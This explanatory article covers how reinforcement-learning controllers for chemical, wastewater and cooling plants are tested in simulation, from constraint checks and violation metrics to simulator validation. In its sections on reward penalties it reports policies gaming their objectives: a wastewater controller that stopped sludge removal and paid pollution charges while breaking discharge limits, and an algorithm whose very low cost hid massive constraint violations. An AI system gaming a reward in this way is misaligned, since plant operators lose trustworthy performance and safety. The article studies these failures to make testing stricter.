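# Testing reinforcement-learning controllers for industrial plants in simulation before deployment

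## What a learned plant controller does and why it is tested in simulation

Industrial plants such as chemical reactors, district heating networks and water works need constant small corrections to keep temperatures, levels and pressures where their operators want them. Automatic controllers make most of these corrections by reading sensors, computing a response and moving valves, pumps and heaters. In a conventional controller, an engineer has written the rule that turns readings into responses. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, produces the rule by trial and error. Engineers define a numerical score for how well the plant operates, and an algorithm tries actions and adjusts the rule to favour those that score well. The trained rule is called a *policy*, and a policy that runs a plant is a learned controller.

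The trial and error usually takes place in a simulator, a computer model of the plant, as does most of the testing. Before a learned controller runs on real equipment, engineers check whether it keeps the simulated plant within its limits when they add errors to the sensor readings, vary the weather and the load, and start from difficult conditions. Passing shows only that the controller kept the model within its limits under the conditions tested. It is harder to establish how far that result carries over to the real plant.

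### An invented reactor

The plant in this example is small enough to calculate by hand, and all its numbers are invented. A stirred tank holds a liquid that gives off heat as it reacts. Cold water flowing through a jacket around the tank removes the heat, and one valve sets the flow. The operators want the liquid at 90 °C, with an operating limit of 95 °C, above which the product starts to degrade. At 100 °C an independent trip, with its own sensor and its own valve, stops the feed. The controller receives a temperature reading every 10 seconds, or 360 an hour and 8,640 a day.

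The operating limit, 95 °C, is 5 °C above the target, and the trip is another 5 °C above that. If the cooling weakened and the liquid warmed by half a degree a minute, it would reach the limit after ten minutes, or 60 readings, and the trip ten minutes later. In a real reaction of this kind, the temperature could rise faster, since hotter liquid tends to react faster and give off more heat.

### From the feedback loop to the shutdown system

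The lowest layer of control is the feedback loop, which holds one variable at its target, or setpoint. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers dominate this layer, as Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, note. On the reactor, a PID controller takes the error e, which is the reading minus 90 °C, and sets the cooling valve to

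opening = base + Kp · e + Ki · (e summed over time) + Kd · (rate of change of e).

Suppose Kp is 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree. A reading of 92 °C, 2 degrees above the setpoint, then opens the valve 10 points beyond its base position. The proportional term alone would leave the reactor slightly warm after a lasting change in the feed, because it adds cooling only while an error remains. The summed term keeps growing until the error is gone, and the rate term adds cooling while the temperature is still climbing.

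A large plant runs many such loops inside a distributed control system. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company that makes a widely used one called CENTUM, defines it on its *OpreX Control* page as a platform that joins the operators' screens, control logic, alarms and historical records. Yokogawa's *Control Functions of CENTUM CS 3000* describes an earlier generation of CENTUM, in which each PID loop is a "function block" inside a field control station, the computer that exchanges signals with the sensors and valves.

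PID control is precise in simple conditions but handles large disturbances and long dead time (the delay between an action and its effect) poorly, according to Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* page. That page advertises an alternative to PID, but Bloor and colleagues also say that PID loops are hard to tune on processes that are complex or change over time.

A supervisory layer above the loops chooses their setpoints. It might move the reactor's target temperature by a degree or two as the feed or the price of energy changes. The standard advanced method is model predictive control (MPC), which relies on an explicit model of the process. At every step, it predicts how the plant would behave over a period such as the next half hour under many possible sequences of moves. It picks the cheapest sequence that stays inside the limits, applies only the first move, and starts again with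 the next reading. Because the calculation includes the 95 °C limit, MPC can add cooling well before the reactor reaches that temperature. Bloor and colleagues list three difficulties with MPC: heavy computation when the choices are discrete, the treatment of uncertainty, and strongly nonlinear behaviour.

The shutdown system is separate from both layers. On large sites it is a safety instrumented system. Yokogawa, for example, sells ProSafe-RS as a separate system, though its alarms appear on the same screens as the control system's. Because of this separation, a learned controller can adjust the cooling valve but cannot change the point at which the shutdown system trips.

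Researchers have placed learned controllers at both control layers. The survey by Bloor and colleagues does not cover shutdown. In the lower layer, a policy can move valves directly, as one did in Yokogawa's 35-day field test on a distillation column. Many researchers prefer to keep the PID controller and add to it. McClement and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, trained an agent on many different simulated processes so that it could quickly tune the controller of a new one. Bloor and colleagues built the PID formula into the policy itself. In the upper layer, they let a policy set economic schedules for an MPC that keeps the process within its constraints. Zhang and Li used a policy to update an MPC's model as the plant changed, for instance as a catalyst lost its activity.

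What can go wrong depends on the layer at which the policy acts. On the invented reactor, a bad action from a policy that controls the valve directly reaches the cooling water within one reading. A policy that only sets targets has a PID loop beneath it to smooth its moves, but the loop will still bring the reactor to a bad target, such as 96 °C, and hold it there.

### State, action, reward and policy

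The *state* is the condition of the plant at one moment: for the reactor, the temperature of the liquid and the concentration of the chemicals in it. The *action* is what the controller sets, here the opening of the cooling valve. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, and the policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Bloor and colleagues follow control engineers in minimising a cost where machine-learning researchers maximise a reward; one is the other with its sign changed. With x for the state, u for the action and φ for the cost of a step, the algorithm looks for the policy with the smallest expected total

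E[ φ(x₀, u₀, x₁) + φ(x₁, u₁, x₂) + … + φ(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1}, x_T) ]

over a run of T steps. The total is an expectation because the same action in the same state can have different results. In the survey's own example, a process at medium temperature receives a high flow of coolant. It drops to low temperature with 90% probability and stays where it was with 10%, because of some disturbance.

A total of this kind can hide a violation of an operating limit. Suppose the invented reactor's penalty at each reading is the square of its error in degrees from the 90 °C target. Two minutes at 96 °C give 12 readings with a penalty of 36 each, or 432 in total. At 91 °C the penalty is 1 per reading, so 72 minutes there also add up to 432. The algorithm treats the two as equal, although the first breaks the operating limit and the second does no harm.

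Bloor and colleagues therefore specify the limits separately from the cost, requiring the state at each step to stay inside an allowed set with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ at 0.001, the reactor could exceed its limit at an average of eight or nine of the 8,640 readings each day and still comply. They also warn that the usual constrained form of reinforcement learning meets its limits only in expectation, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems. Standard formulations also do not by themselves guarantee stability or the exact settling on a setpoint that plant engineers expect from classical control. A learned controller thus has fewer theoretical guarantees than the controller it replaces, so testing has to provide some of the missing assurance.

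### Why the plant is the wrong place to learn

An algorithm that learns by trial and error makes mistakes as it learns, and early in training its actions can be close to random. On the reactor, some of those actions would shut the cooling valve while the reaction was running. Each time, the trip would stop the feed and the operators would lose production.

Learning on the plant would also be slow. At one action every 10 seconds, a million steps take about 116 days of continuous operation. Yokogawa presents its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), as practical because it needs fewer trials than general reinforcement learning. Fewer trials take less time, but each one is still risky. Bloor and colleagues describe the cost of gathering data as prohibitive for batch processes, which make products such as pharmaceuticals one lot at a time.

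Engineers can run a simulator faster than real time, reset it after every mistake, and create faults on demand. For example, they can combine a cooling failure with a faulty thermometer on the hottest day of the year and repeat the test fifty times, which no operator would do in a real plant.

A policy trained on a model also learns the model's errors. In work that the same survey describes, Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained a policy at length on an approximate model and then further on the true process, so that it could adapt. Model errors are more awkward in testing, because stress tests deliberately push the plant into unusual conditions, where a simulator built from ordinary operating records is least reliable. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, point out that a model built from data may not hold far beyond the conditions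 it came from. A model built from physics may reach further, but it often takes a lot of labour to build.

Varying the simulator's settings helps only in part. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the numbers in a model from uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. An engineer can run the invented reactor with a hundred different rates of heat transfer, but if the simulator leaves out a side reaction that starts at 94 °C, none of those runs will include it.

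### The true state and the reading

The policy in the formula above acts on the state. On a plant no controller receives the state. It receives readings, and a reading is the true value plus an error:

reading = true value + bias + noise.

Noise changes from one reading to the next and averages out over time, but bias persists. Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads 2 °C low. A good controller brings the *reading* to 90 °C, which puts the liquid at 92 °C, only 3 °C below the operating limit of 95 °C. If a disturbance then raises the reading to 94 °C, the liquid is at 96 °C and over its limit, but a check on the logged readings would miss the violation. Noise can cause the opposite mistake. If the true temperature is 94.6 °C and the error is +0.8 °C, the reading is 95.4 °C, and the check would count a violation that never happened.

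Some variables have no direct reading. Lawrence and colleagues explain that product quality is often too difficult or expensive to measure continuously, so plants estimate it from easier measurements such as temperatures and flows. The estimator, called a *soft sensor*, is itself a model, so a learned controller that acts on its output is subject to the estimator's errors as well as its own.

A simulator computes the true temperature, adds the sensor error and passes only the resulting reading to the policy. The policy therefore acts on the reading, as it would on the plant, while the engineer checks for violations using the true state. A test that checks the readings instead will pass a controller that keeps a faulty thermometer at exactly 90 °C, whatever the true temperature is. This mistake is easy to make because only readings are available on a real plant, and people who write the checks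 often start from the plant's alarm settings.

### Where learned controllers stand in late 2026

Lawrence and colleagues (2024) listed reinforcement learning among the methods that industry had applied in "some niche applications". Yokogawa began selling its reinforcement-learning algorithm, FKDPP, in February 2023 as software for small controllers at the edge of the plant network, with optional consulting and training (Yokogawa, 2023). Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents were in use at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

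Then, in November 2026, learned control became part of the main product. Yokogawa's press release of 17 November, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), announced AI functions as standard in CENTUM, with version R7.02 on sale from 19 November. The two functions in its title are "AI control" and "AI estimation".

*L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (Le Fil IA, 2026) gives more detail, but software agents wrote it and no person read it before publication, so a buyer should check it against the manuals. It describes AI estimation as a soft sensor and AI control as FKDPP running as a control block inside the field control station. Operators monitor the block from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. According to the article, the policy trains on a simulator, and the plant's operator evaluates it before it goes into service. The article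 also reports early results from Fadhili, where control agents run the unit that removes acid gases. The unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, though a detailed evaluation is still to come.

Many plants could eventually use the new function. Yokogawa has supplied about 31,000 CENTUM systems in 120 countries over more than 50 years, according to AZoRobotics' *Yokogawa to Release OpreX Universal Autonomous Control System R1.01* (2026). That is the number of systems sold, and each plant must still upgrade, train a policy for its own process and accept that policy before it can use the new function. But if the operator does the evaluating, as Le Fil IA reports, more of the testing will fall to plant engineers who have never tested a learned controller.

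### The order of the work

Engineers first turn the plant's limits into exact checks on the true state, because without them no simulated run can pass or fail. They then build the simulator and compare it with records from the plant, because every later result depends on the simulator.

Engineers also test the controller against disturbances: noise, delays and lost readings, slow drift in the sensors, changes in weather, load and feedstock, and different starting states. They cannot try every combination. Bloor and colleagues note that a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables. Even ten variables at ten levels each give ten billion states. Engineers therefore have to test a sample, and they should set the number of runs and the pass mark before they look at the results.

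After that they test the safety layers around the policy, including the conventional controller that takes over when the policy fails. The plant trial comes last and is done in stages, and the operators can take back control at each stage.

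## Turning the plant's limits into constraint checks

"Keep the reactor below 95 °C" is clear to an operator but not precise enough for an automated test. Engineers have to decide whether the limit applies to the liquid's actual temperature or the thermometer reading, how often to check it, and whether ten seconds at 95.1 °C counts as a violation. They have to settle such details for every limit before the first test, because a controller can pass under one interpretation and fail under another.

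### What a check contains

A constraint check consists of a variable, a bound, a sampling interval and an allowance, which may be zero. For the invented reactor, the list might begin like this:

| Variable | Bound | When to check | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid temperature | below 100 °C, the trip point | every simulator step | none |
| Liquid temperature | at most 95 °C | every simulator step | up to 1 °C over, for up to 2 minutes at a time and 15 minutes a day |
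| Movement of the cooling valve | at most 10 percentage points per action | every action | none |
| Cooling water flow | average of at most 40 litres a minute | every 60-minute window | none |

Both temperature checks use the true state, because sensor errors can hide violations or create false ones. On the plant, where only readings are available, the same checks need a margin. If the thermometer may be off by 1 °C, the alarm for a 95 °C limit should be set at 94 °C.

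The list includes the valve because a controller can keep the process within every limit and still be unusable. In *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning-Based WRRF Control Optimization*, Croll, Ikuma and colleagues (2024) trained controllers on a standard simulation of a wastewater plant. One algorithm produced a controller that met the limits on the treated water but tended to jump between very low and very high oxygen setpoints, which would have caused excess wear on real equipment.

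The sampling interval matters most for short violations. Hourly readings would detect a 14-minute excursion only about one time in four. A check every 10 seconds would detect it but could still miss the peak of a fast reaction. It is safer to check at the simulator's time steps, which are often shorter than the controller's.

Some simulators also reset the state to a permitted value after a violation, so it matters whether the check runs before or after the reset. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine simulated planning and control problems with explicit limits. One is an air-separation plant that stores its products. When a product overfills its storage, the program records the violation and then resets the stock to the maximum. A check after the reset would miss the violation. Even a check before the reset would understate a long overflow, because every step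 starts again from a permitted level.

### Hard and soft limits

A *hard limit* must hold at every step. A plant may exceed a *soft limit* within a stated allowance, or may have to respect it only on average. Bloor and colleagues similarly distinguish hard safety, which applies at every time step, from statistical safety, which applies in expectation. They add that process plants typically need hard safety both while a policy is learning and after deployment. Violations during training do no damage in a simulator, but they do if the policy keeps learning after installation.

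Engineers can usually sort the limits by how much harm a single violation would do. At 100 °C the reactor trips and production stops, even if the controller has kept within the limit for the past month. The product only begins to degrade at 95 °C, so a few seconds slightly above that temperature do little harm. A brief surge in cooling water use does no harm if the total over the hour stays within the supply.

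A limit on an average still needs an exactly defined time window. Suppose the reactor draws 20 litres a minute until 9:30, 60 until 10:30, and 20 again after that. The average is 40 from 9:00 to 10:00 and from 10:00 to 11:00, but 60 from 9:30 to 10:30. If the limit is between 40 and 60, the controller passes a check on clock hours but fails a check on every 60-minute window.

### Measuring a violation

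Let T_k be the true temperature at step k of a run with N steps, each lasting Δt, and let T_max be the limit. The excess at that step is

d_k = max(0, T_k − T_max),

which is zero whenever the temperature is within the limit. For a lower limit, the excess is max(0, T_min − T_k). Several measures follow from it:

- violation rate = (number of steps with d_k > 0) / N
- total duration = Δt × (number of steps with d_k > 0)
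- longest violation = Δt × (longest unbroken series of such steps)
- peak depth = the largest d_k in the run
- accumulated excess = Δt × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N), in degree-minutes

These measures describe a single run, but a test has many. The *worst case* is the largest peak depth across all runs. Adding runs can raise it but never lower it, so a worst case from 50 runs is not comparable with one from 5,000.

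*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a steadier measure of the bad end of the results. Bloor and colleagues define it through a second quantity, the *value at risk*, which is the cost that only a chosen small share of outcomes exceeds. CVaR is the average cost of the outcomes beyond that point. To calculate it for the worst 5% of n runs, an engineer sorts the runs by peak depth, from the largest D₁ downwards, takes the first m = 0.05n of them, and averages:

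CVaR = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_m) / m.

Suppose that in 200 runs of the reactor, 190 have no violation, nine peak at 1 °C over the limit, and one peaks at 8 °C over. The mean peak depth is 17/200, or 0.085 °C. The worst 5% are ten runs, so the CVaR at that level is 17/10, or 1.7 °C. If the trip is 5 °C above the operating limit, the CVaR is well below it, even though one run went 3 °C past it. The results should therefore include the worst case as well as CVaR, at least for a hard limit.

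Researchers can also use CVaR during training. Bloor and colleagues describe two supply-chain studies in which researchers added a limit on CVaR to the usual goal of high average profit. The resulting policies did much better in the worst cases, often with only a small drop in average profit.

### Two controllers with the same violation rate

Controllers A and B each run the reactor for a simulated day, and under each the temperature is above the 95 °C limit for 1% of the day, or 14.4 minutes. Under controller A, it exceeds the limit by 0.2 °C at 86 scattered readings, for about 10 seconds each time. Under controller B, it exceeds the limit once, rising steadily to 103 °C and then falling steadily. The simulation leaves the trip switched off, so the log shows how far the temperature would go under the controller alone.

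| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 1% | 1% |
| Total duration | 14.4 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| Longest violation | 10 seconds | 14.4 minutes |
| Peak depth | 0.2 °C | 8 °C |
| Accumulated excess | 2.9 degree-minutes | 57.6 degree-minutes |
| Time above the trip point | none | 5.4 minutes |

Under controller B, the temperature exceeds the limit by an average of 4 °C for 14.4 minutes, which gives an accumulated excess of 57.6 °C·minutes. The temperature is above 100 °C for three-eighths of that time, or 5.4 minutes. On the plant, the trip would have stopped the feed.

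Controller A passes both temperature checks in the list above, and controller B fails both. The violation rate does not distinguish them, and neither would a chance constraint. If B's excursion is equally likely at any time of day, both controllers stay below 95 °C with 99% probability at any given moment.

### Why a cap on expected cost allows a dangerous run

Most research on reinforcement learning with limits uses the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a second running total to the ordinary problem. With φ_t for the operating cost at step t and c_t for a separate cost of violations, the algorithm looks for the policy that solves

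minimise E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ κ.

The cap κ is the violation budget. The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and values below 1 give later steps less weight. A problem with several limits can have a cost and a cap for each.

The cap applies only in expectation, so it does not forbid any single violation. Suppose the reactor's violation cost is the accumulated excess, without discounting, and the cap is 3 degree-minutes a day. Controller A meets the cap with 2.9. A controller C that behaves perfectly on 19 days out of 20 and has B's excursion on the twentieth also meets it, with an average of 57.6/20, or about 2.9, but would trip the reactor about 18 times a year. CVaR detects this because the excursion days are exactly the worst 5% and their mean peak depth is 8 °C.

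A cap of zero would close this gap in theory. Violation costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. But a training algorithm estimates the average from a limited number of runs and satisfies the cap only approximately, so engineers would still have to test the trained controller run by run.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of budget to a greenhouse controller in a simulation of 40 days of winter lettuce. The policy set the heating, ventilation and CO₂ supply every half hour. It was supposed to keep the air between 10 and 20 °C, at no more than 80% humidity and between 500 and 1,600 parts per million of CO₂. At each step, the program multiplied each variable's distance outside its range by a fixed weight and added the results. The policy had a budget of 0.7 for the total.

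During training, the algorithm subtracted λ times the violation cost from the profit and adjusted the multiplier λ after every four runs:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.01 × (average violation cost − 0.7)).

λ rises when violations exceed the budget, which increases the penalty on them, and falls when violations are below it, which gives profit more weight. Training therefore tends to bring average violations to the budget, with little incentive to go lower. The finished controller averaged 0.698 ± 0.029. If the 0.029 is the spread between runs and is roughly symmetrical, nearly half of the runs exceeded the budget.

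An ordinary learned controller with a fixed penalty averaged 0.858. Compared with that controller, cumulative violations were lower by 20.3% for humidity, 15.6% for CO₂ and 9.2% for temperature. Most of the violations remained for all three, so the reductions fall well short of compliance with the ranges. The conditions were also favourable, because the test used a single weather record with some added noise and a perfect six-hour forecast.

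A single total also hides what kind of violations occurred. One degree too warm for one half-hour step adds 0.005. Without discounting, either 70 hours at 21 °C or 7 hours at 30 °C would use up the budget of 0.7, and few growers would consider them equally bad. Discounting also distorts the total, because with γ at 0.98, the value in the greenhouse study, a violation one day later has only 38% of the weight of the same violation now. Discounting helps some algorithms learn, but a test should add up violations at full weight, and separately for each variable.

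### Why a penalty in the reward is not a check

Many controllers learn without any separate cap. The engineer subtracts something from the reward for each violation, or in the notation of costs uses

modified cost = φ + β · max(0, c − κ),

where β sets the size of the penalty. Bloor and colleagues note that a suitable β can be difficult to find and that the method does not guarantee strict compliance.

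If the reward enforces a limit through a penalty, a policy will break the limit whenever doing so earns more than the penalty deducts. Suppose each extra degree in the reactor speeds up production and earns €30 an hour, while the reward deducts €20 an hour for each degree above 95 °C. Each degree over the limit then adds a net €10 an hour, so the best policy under this reward runs the reactor too hot all day. A €40 deduction would keep the policy within the limit, but only until the product's price rose enough for each extra degree to earn more than €40 an hour.

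Something very similar happened in the wastewater simulation. Bacteria in such a plant consume the pollutants and grow into sludge, some of which operators regularly remove. Croll and colleagues rewarded their controllers for a low total cost, made up of sludge disposal, a charge for pollutants in the discharged water, and energy for aeration, mixing and pumping. A controller with seven actions cut the total by 8.1% and kept the water within its limits. A controller that could also adjust sludge removal all but stopped removing sludge, because disposal was the largest cost, and paid the simulated pollution charge instead. The total fell by 11.5%, but the discharged water no longer met the limits.

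Judged on cost alone, the second controller was better. Croll and colleagues suggest that the simulation may have set the price of pollution too low. A higher price might well have fixed the problem in this case, but engineers could only find out with a constraint check, which compares the water with its limits.

Ramanujam and colleagues found an extreme case in a problem about expanding a power system. They used a conventional optimiser to calculate the cheapest plan that respects every limit, and it cost 267.7. An algorithm called DDPGLag reached a plan that cost 19, with a violation cost of 689,140. No permitted plan can be cheaper than the optimum, so the score alone showed that the algorithm had broken the limits. Engineers who can calculate such an optimum for their own plant can easily check whether a policy's score beats it, though this check misses policies that break limits and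 score badly.

Penalties and a stricter limit are still useful in training. Engineers might train the reactor's policy against a limit of 93 °C, so that the temperature stays below 95 °C despite the policy's ordinary errors. The test should still use 95 °C and calculate violations from the logged true states, using code that shares nothing with the reward function.

### How often trained controllers break their limits

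Algorithms designed for constrained problems do not reliably solve them. Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight such algorithms, and at least one did reasonably well on several problems, including power generation, inventory and compressor maintenance. But their standard for success was a reward within 35% of the optimum at a low violation cost, which allowed a small number of violations.

None of the eight algorithms met even that standard in blending, the two problems of scheduling batches on shared equipment, or production planning for the air-separation plant. The best possible reward in blending was 1,800. Six algorithms earned almost nothing there, and the other two earned 225 and 524 but had violation costs above 33,000. The researchers attributed the difficulty to yes-or-no decisions and strongly nonlinear limits, both common in process plants.

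Violation costs from different problems are on different scales. One of the batch-scheduling problems adds 1 whenever a stock is outside its bounds, no matter how far, while the air-separation problem adds an amount that grows with the overflow. The lowest cost any algorithm reached was 71 in the first and 11,748 in the second, but comparing those numbers doesn't show which plant's violations would be worse.

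A policy with less freedom can do much better. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control of Chemical Processes*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) simulated an industrial reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Operators usually run such a reactor by a recipe, for example by raising the feed at a set rate until the contents reach a certain mass, while PID loops hold the temperature. Brandner and Lucia kept the recipe and let the policy choose only its 14 numbers, including the temperature setpoints and PID settings. For comparison, they trained other policies to control the feed and the water temperatures directly.

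The researchers trained 288 direct policies, using 96 combinations of settings for each of three rewards, and tested each policy from 50 starting states that had not occurred in training. Only 58 policies finished all 50 batches within the five hours allowed. Of those, only two broke a limit in fewer than 5% of the recorded states. The better one broke a limit in 1.54% of states, an average of 6.3 states per batch, and was slower than the researchers' hand-tuned recipe.

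The learned recipes broke no limit in any of the 50 batches under any of the three rewards Brandner and Lucia used, and on average they finished more than an hour sooner than the hand-tuned recipe. The hand-tuned recipe and a model predictive controller rarely broke a limit, each doing so in at most 0.03% of states on average. The predictive controller had the advantage of an exact model of the reactor, which is not available for any real plant.

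Much of the improvement probably comes from the structure. A policy that only picks 14 numbers for an expert-designed recipe has few ways to act erratically, and the PID loops correct small errors between its decisions. The study counts violating states but doesn't measure how severe they are, so the 1.54% could be all trivial overshoots or include a serious one. The learned recipes had no violations, but fifty batches are too few to rule out a rare one, and all of them ran on the same reactor model used in training.

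## Building the simulator and checking how far it can be trusted

A constraint check on the true state is no more accurate than the simulator that computes that state. If the simulated reactor cools more easily than the real one, a controller can keep the simulated reactor below 95 °C in every run and still overheat the real one. Engineers therefore need to know under which conditions the simulator's predictions hold, and for how long into a run.

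### Equations, plant records or both

A physical simulator calculates the state from balances of mass and energy. For the invented reactor, the main equation is

m · c · dT/dt = Q_reaction − Q_feed − U · A · (T − T_jacket).

The left side is the liquid's mass times its specific heat times the rate at which its temperature T changes. The reaction adds heat, the cold feed absorbs some of it, and the jacket removes the rest through a wall of area A. The heat-transfer coefficient U measures how easily heat crosses that wall.

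A physical simulator can be useful for conditions missing from the plant's records, because an energy balance applies at 99 °C as well as at 90 °C. But the simulator's constants can be hard to determine. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic note in *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) that the standard physical models of wastewater treatment have many parameters, which experts must calibrate and which the data may not determine uniquely. Two sets of constants can then fit the records of normal operation equally well but give different predictions for unusual conditions.

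A learned simulator is a statistical model, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to the plant's records. They don't have to write equations for the chemistry, but the records are often poor. Simethy and colleagues used two years of data from Avedøre, a full-scale wastewater plant. The data cover 906,815 time steps, but 43% of the values are missing, and the interval between readings varies from 1 to 20 minutes.

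A more basic difficulty is that the old controller was running the plant when the data were recorded. Suppose a good PID controller holds the reactor at 90 °C by opening the cooling valve whenever the feed becomes more reactive. The records then contain large valve movements and a nearly constant temperature, and a model fitted to them may show almost no effect of the valve. With a slower controller, high temperatures and a wide-open valve occur together, so the fitted model might even predict that cooling water heats the reactor. Either model could predict the plant well under the old controller and fail as soon as a new policy moved the valve for different reasons.

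Records of unusual operation help. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) points to product grade changes, when operators often intervene by hand, which produces richer data. Operators can also deliberately make small valve moves that do not depend on the temperature.

Mixed simulators usually take the form of their equations from physics and the constants from plant records. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, describe one they built at Google DeepMind for a large cooling plant. In it, for example, the power of a pump is a fitted constant times the cube of its speed. The simulator therefore predicts that running the pump 10% faster takes 33% more power, even at speeds outside the records. The fitted constants can still be wrong at those speeds, for instance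 if the pump behaves differently near its maximum.

That simulator needs about 10 seconds to compute a five-minute step. At that speed, one simulated day takes 48 minutes, and a thousand days would take a single computer 33 days. A more detailed model can thus leave engineers with too few runs to find a rare failure.

### The public test plants

Researchers mostly compare controllers on public simulated plants. A good result there is no evidence of how a controller would perform in any particular factory, but engineers can use these plants to try out their test procedure before their own simulator is ready.

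The Tennessee Eastman process has been a standard example of a chemical plant for three decades. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a plant with a reactor, condenser, separator, recycle compressor and stripper, in which four gases react to form two liquid products and a by-product. The recycle matters for testing because it can carry a disturbance from a later unit back to the reactor. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) uses a version with 52 measured variables, 12 variables that the controller can set, and 21 ready-made disturbances. Each run has 960 three-minute steps, or 48 hours, which is too short to show the gradual fouling of a real plant.

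Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1 represents a wastewater plant with five treatment tanks and a settler, and comes with standard weather files. Its main strength is that it standardises the test as well as the plant. In *A Plantwide Simulation Library for Control-Oriented Design*, Territo, Briceno-Mena and Romagnoli (2026) describe it as the closest precedent for a stated evaluation protocol, with set disturbances, sensors and scores. It is less suitable for a plant whose main problem is phosphorus. In *Deep Learning Based Simulators for the Phosphorus Removal Process Control*, Mohammadi, Stokholm-Bjerregaard and colleagues (2024) consider the benchmark models of this family poor representations of real process behaviour, especially for phosphorus removal.

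Most environments for learned controllers simulate a single unit and omit the connections between units, according to Territo and colleagues. The open-source library *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) offers units such as a stirred tank, a multistage extractor and a crystalliser. Users can add disturbances and constraints and compare a policy with a nonlinear model predictive controller. The comparison shows how far the policy's performance falls short of the controller's, and such gaps appeared in the library's own case studies.

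Siemens's Industrial Benchmark reproduces the difficulties of industrial control but does not approximate a real system, as Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) state in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*. The policy adjusts three abstract settings, and the reward falls as consumption and "fatigue", a stand-in for wear, rise. An action affects operating cost five to nine steps later, much of the state is hidden, and the noise varies with the conditions. A policy that fails on the benchmark may well perform poorly on a plant, but none of the benchmark's variables corresponds to a physical limit such as 95 °C.

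DeepMind's cooling model includes chillers, pumps, cooling towers, weather and the PID loops, and the software around it can add sensor noise and drift. The equations are public, but Chervonyi and colleagues did not release the code, so other engineers would have to rebuild the model.

### Comparing the simulator with the plant

Engineers start validating the simulator with records they kept out of the fitting. They should set aside whole weeks from different seasons instead of random readings. Two reactor readings taken 10 seconds apart are nearly identical, so a random split would leave near-copies of almost every test reading in the fitting data.

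The next check compares step responses. An engineer changes one input in the simulator, holds the others constant, and compares the direction, delay, speed and final size of the response with those on the plant. Suppose opening the reactor's cooling valve by 5 percentage points eventually lowers the temperature by 2 °C in both, but the temperature starts to fall after 10 seconds in the simulator and 40 seconds on the plant. A policy trained in this simulator has learned from responses that arrive three readings too early, so on the plant it may keep adding cooling and then overshoot.

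Chervonyi and colleagues made several checks of this kind. Starting more chillers lowered the simulated temperatures, and hotter weather raised the power the chillers needed. At high loads, two chillers used less power than one, as in the real plant's data. These checks would catch an effect with the wrong sign, but most compared trends rather than exact values. The researchers call the checks incomplete and left validation on a real facility to later work.

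### Why 97% accuracy was not enough

A simulator also has to stay accurate when it runs on its own predictions. Mohammadi and colleagues showed how much this differs from predicting one step ahead. They used 19 months of records from a treatment plant at Agtrup in Denmark, where a feedback controller doses iron salts to remove phosphorus. They trained six models to predict the next values from the previous four hours of data, and all six were more than 97% accurate on the test data.

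Then they ran each model as a simulator. It started from real records, and each prediction became part of the input for the next. The iron dose at each step still came from the records. On four sequences from different seasons, no model was reliable throughout. Some drifted towards a flat line. Others followed the ups and downs but at the wrong values, and in one sequence a model produced much larger swings than the real ones. None captured the sudden changes, although some of those may have been sensor faults.

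The 97% is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. Phosphate concentrations usually change little within a minute or two, so repeating the last reading would probably also score well. Engineers should always compare a simulator with this rule, known as *persistence*. The Avedøre study provides much stronger evidence, because its predictions of ammonium, nitrate and oxygen stayed more accurate than persistence over 1,000 steps.

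Both studies fed the models the control actions the plant had taken. Simethy and colleagues also changed the oxygen setpoints and calculated how ammonium would respond, but the plant never ran with those setpoints, so no record can confirm the result.

Errors compound because each prediction starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the factor by which a difference between two states grows in one step under the same actions. After one step the error is at most ε. In the second step that error grows to Lε and the model adds a new ε. After H steps,

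error ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε · (L^H − 1) / (L − 1),

where the last form requires L to differ from 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same kind of growth. For the invented reactor, with one step every 10 seconds and an ε of only 0.01 °C, the bound is:

| Growth per step, L | After 10 minutes (60 steps) | After an hour (360 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C |
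| 1.00 | 0.6 °C | 3.6 °C |
| 1.01 | 0.8 °C | 35 °C |

These are worst cases, since real errors partly cancel. But an L of 1.01 is realistic. When the valves are held fixed in the simulated reactor of Territo and colleagues, small deviations grow by 6% a minute, or about 1% every 10 seconds.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained models on simple simulated systems whose stability they could adjust. The prediction error soon levelled off in stable systems but grew rapidly in systems close to instability. The system's stability affected the error more than the type of model did.

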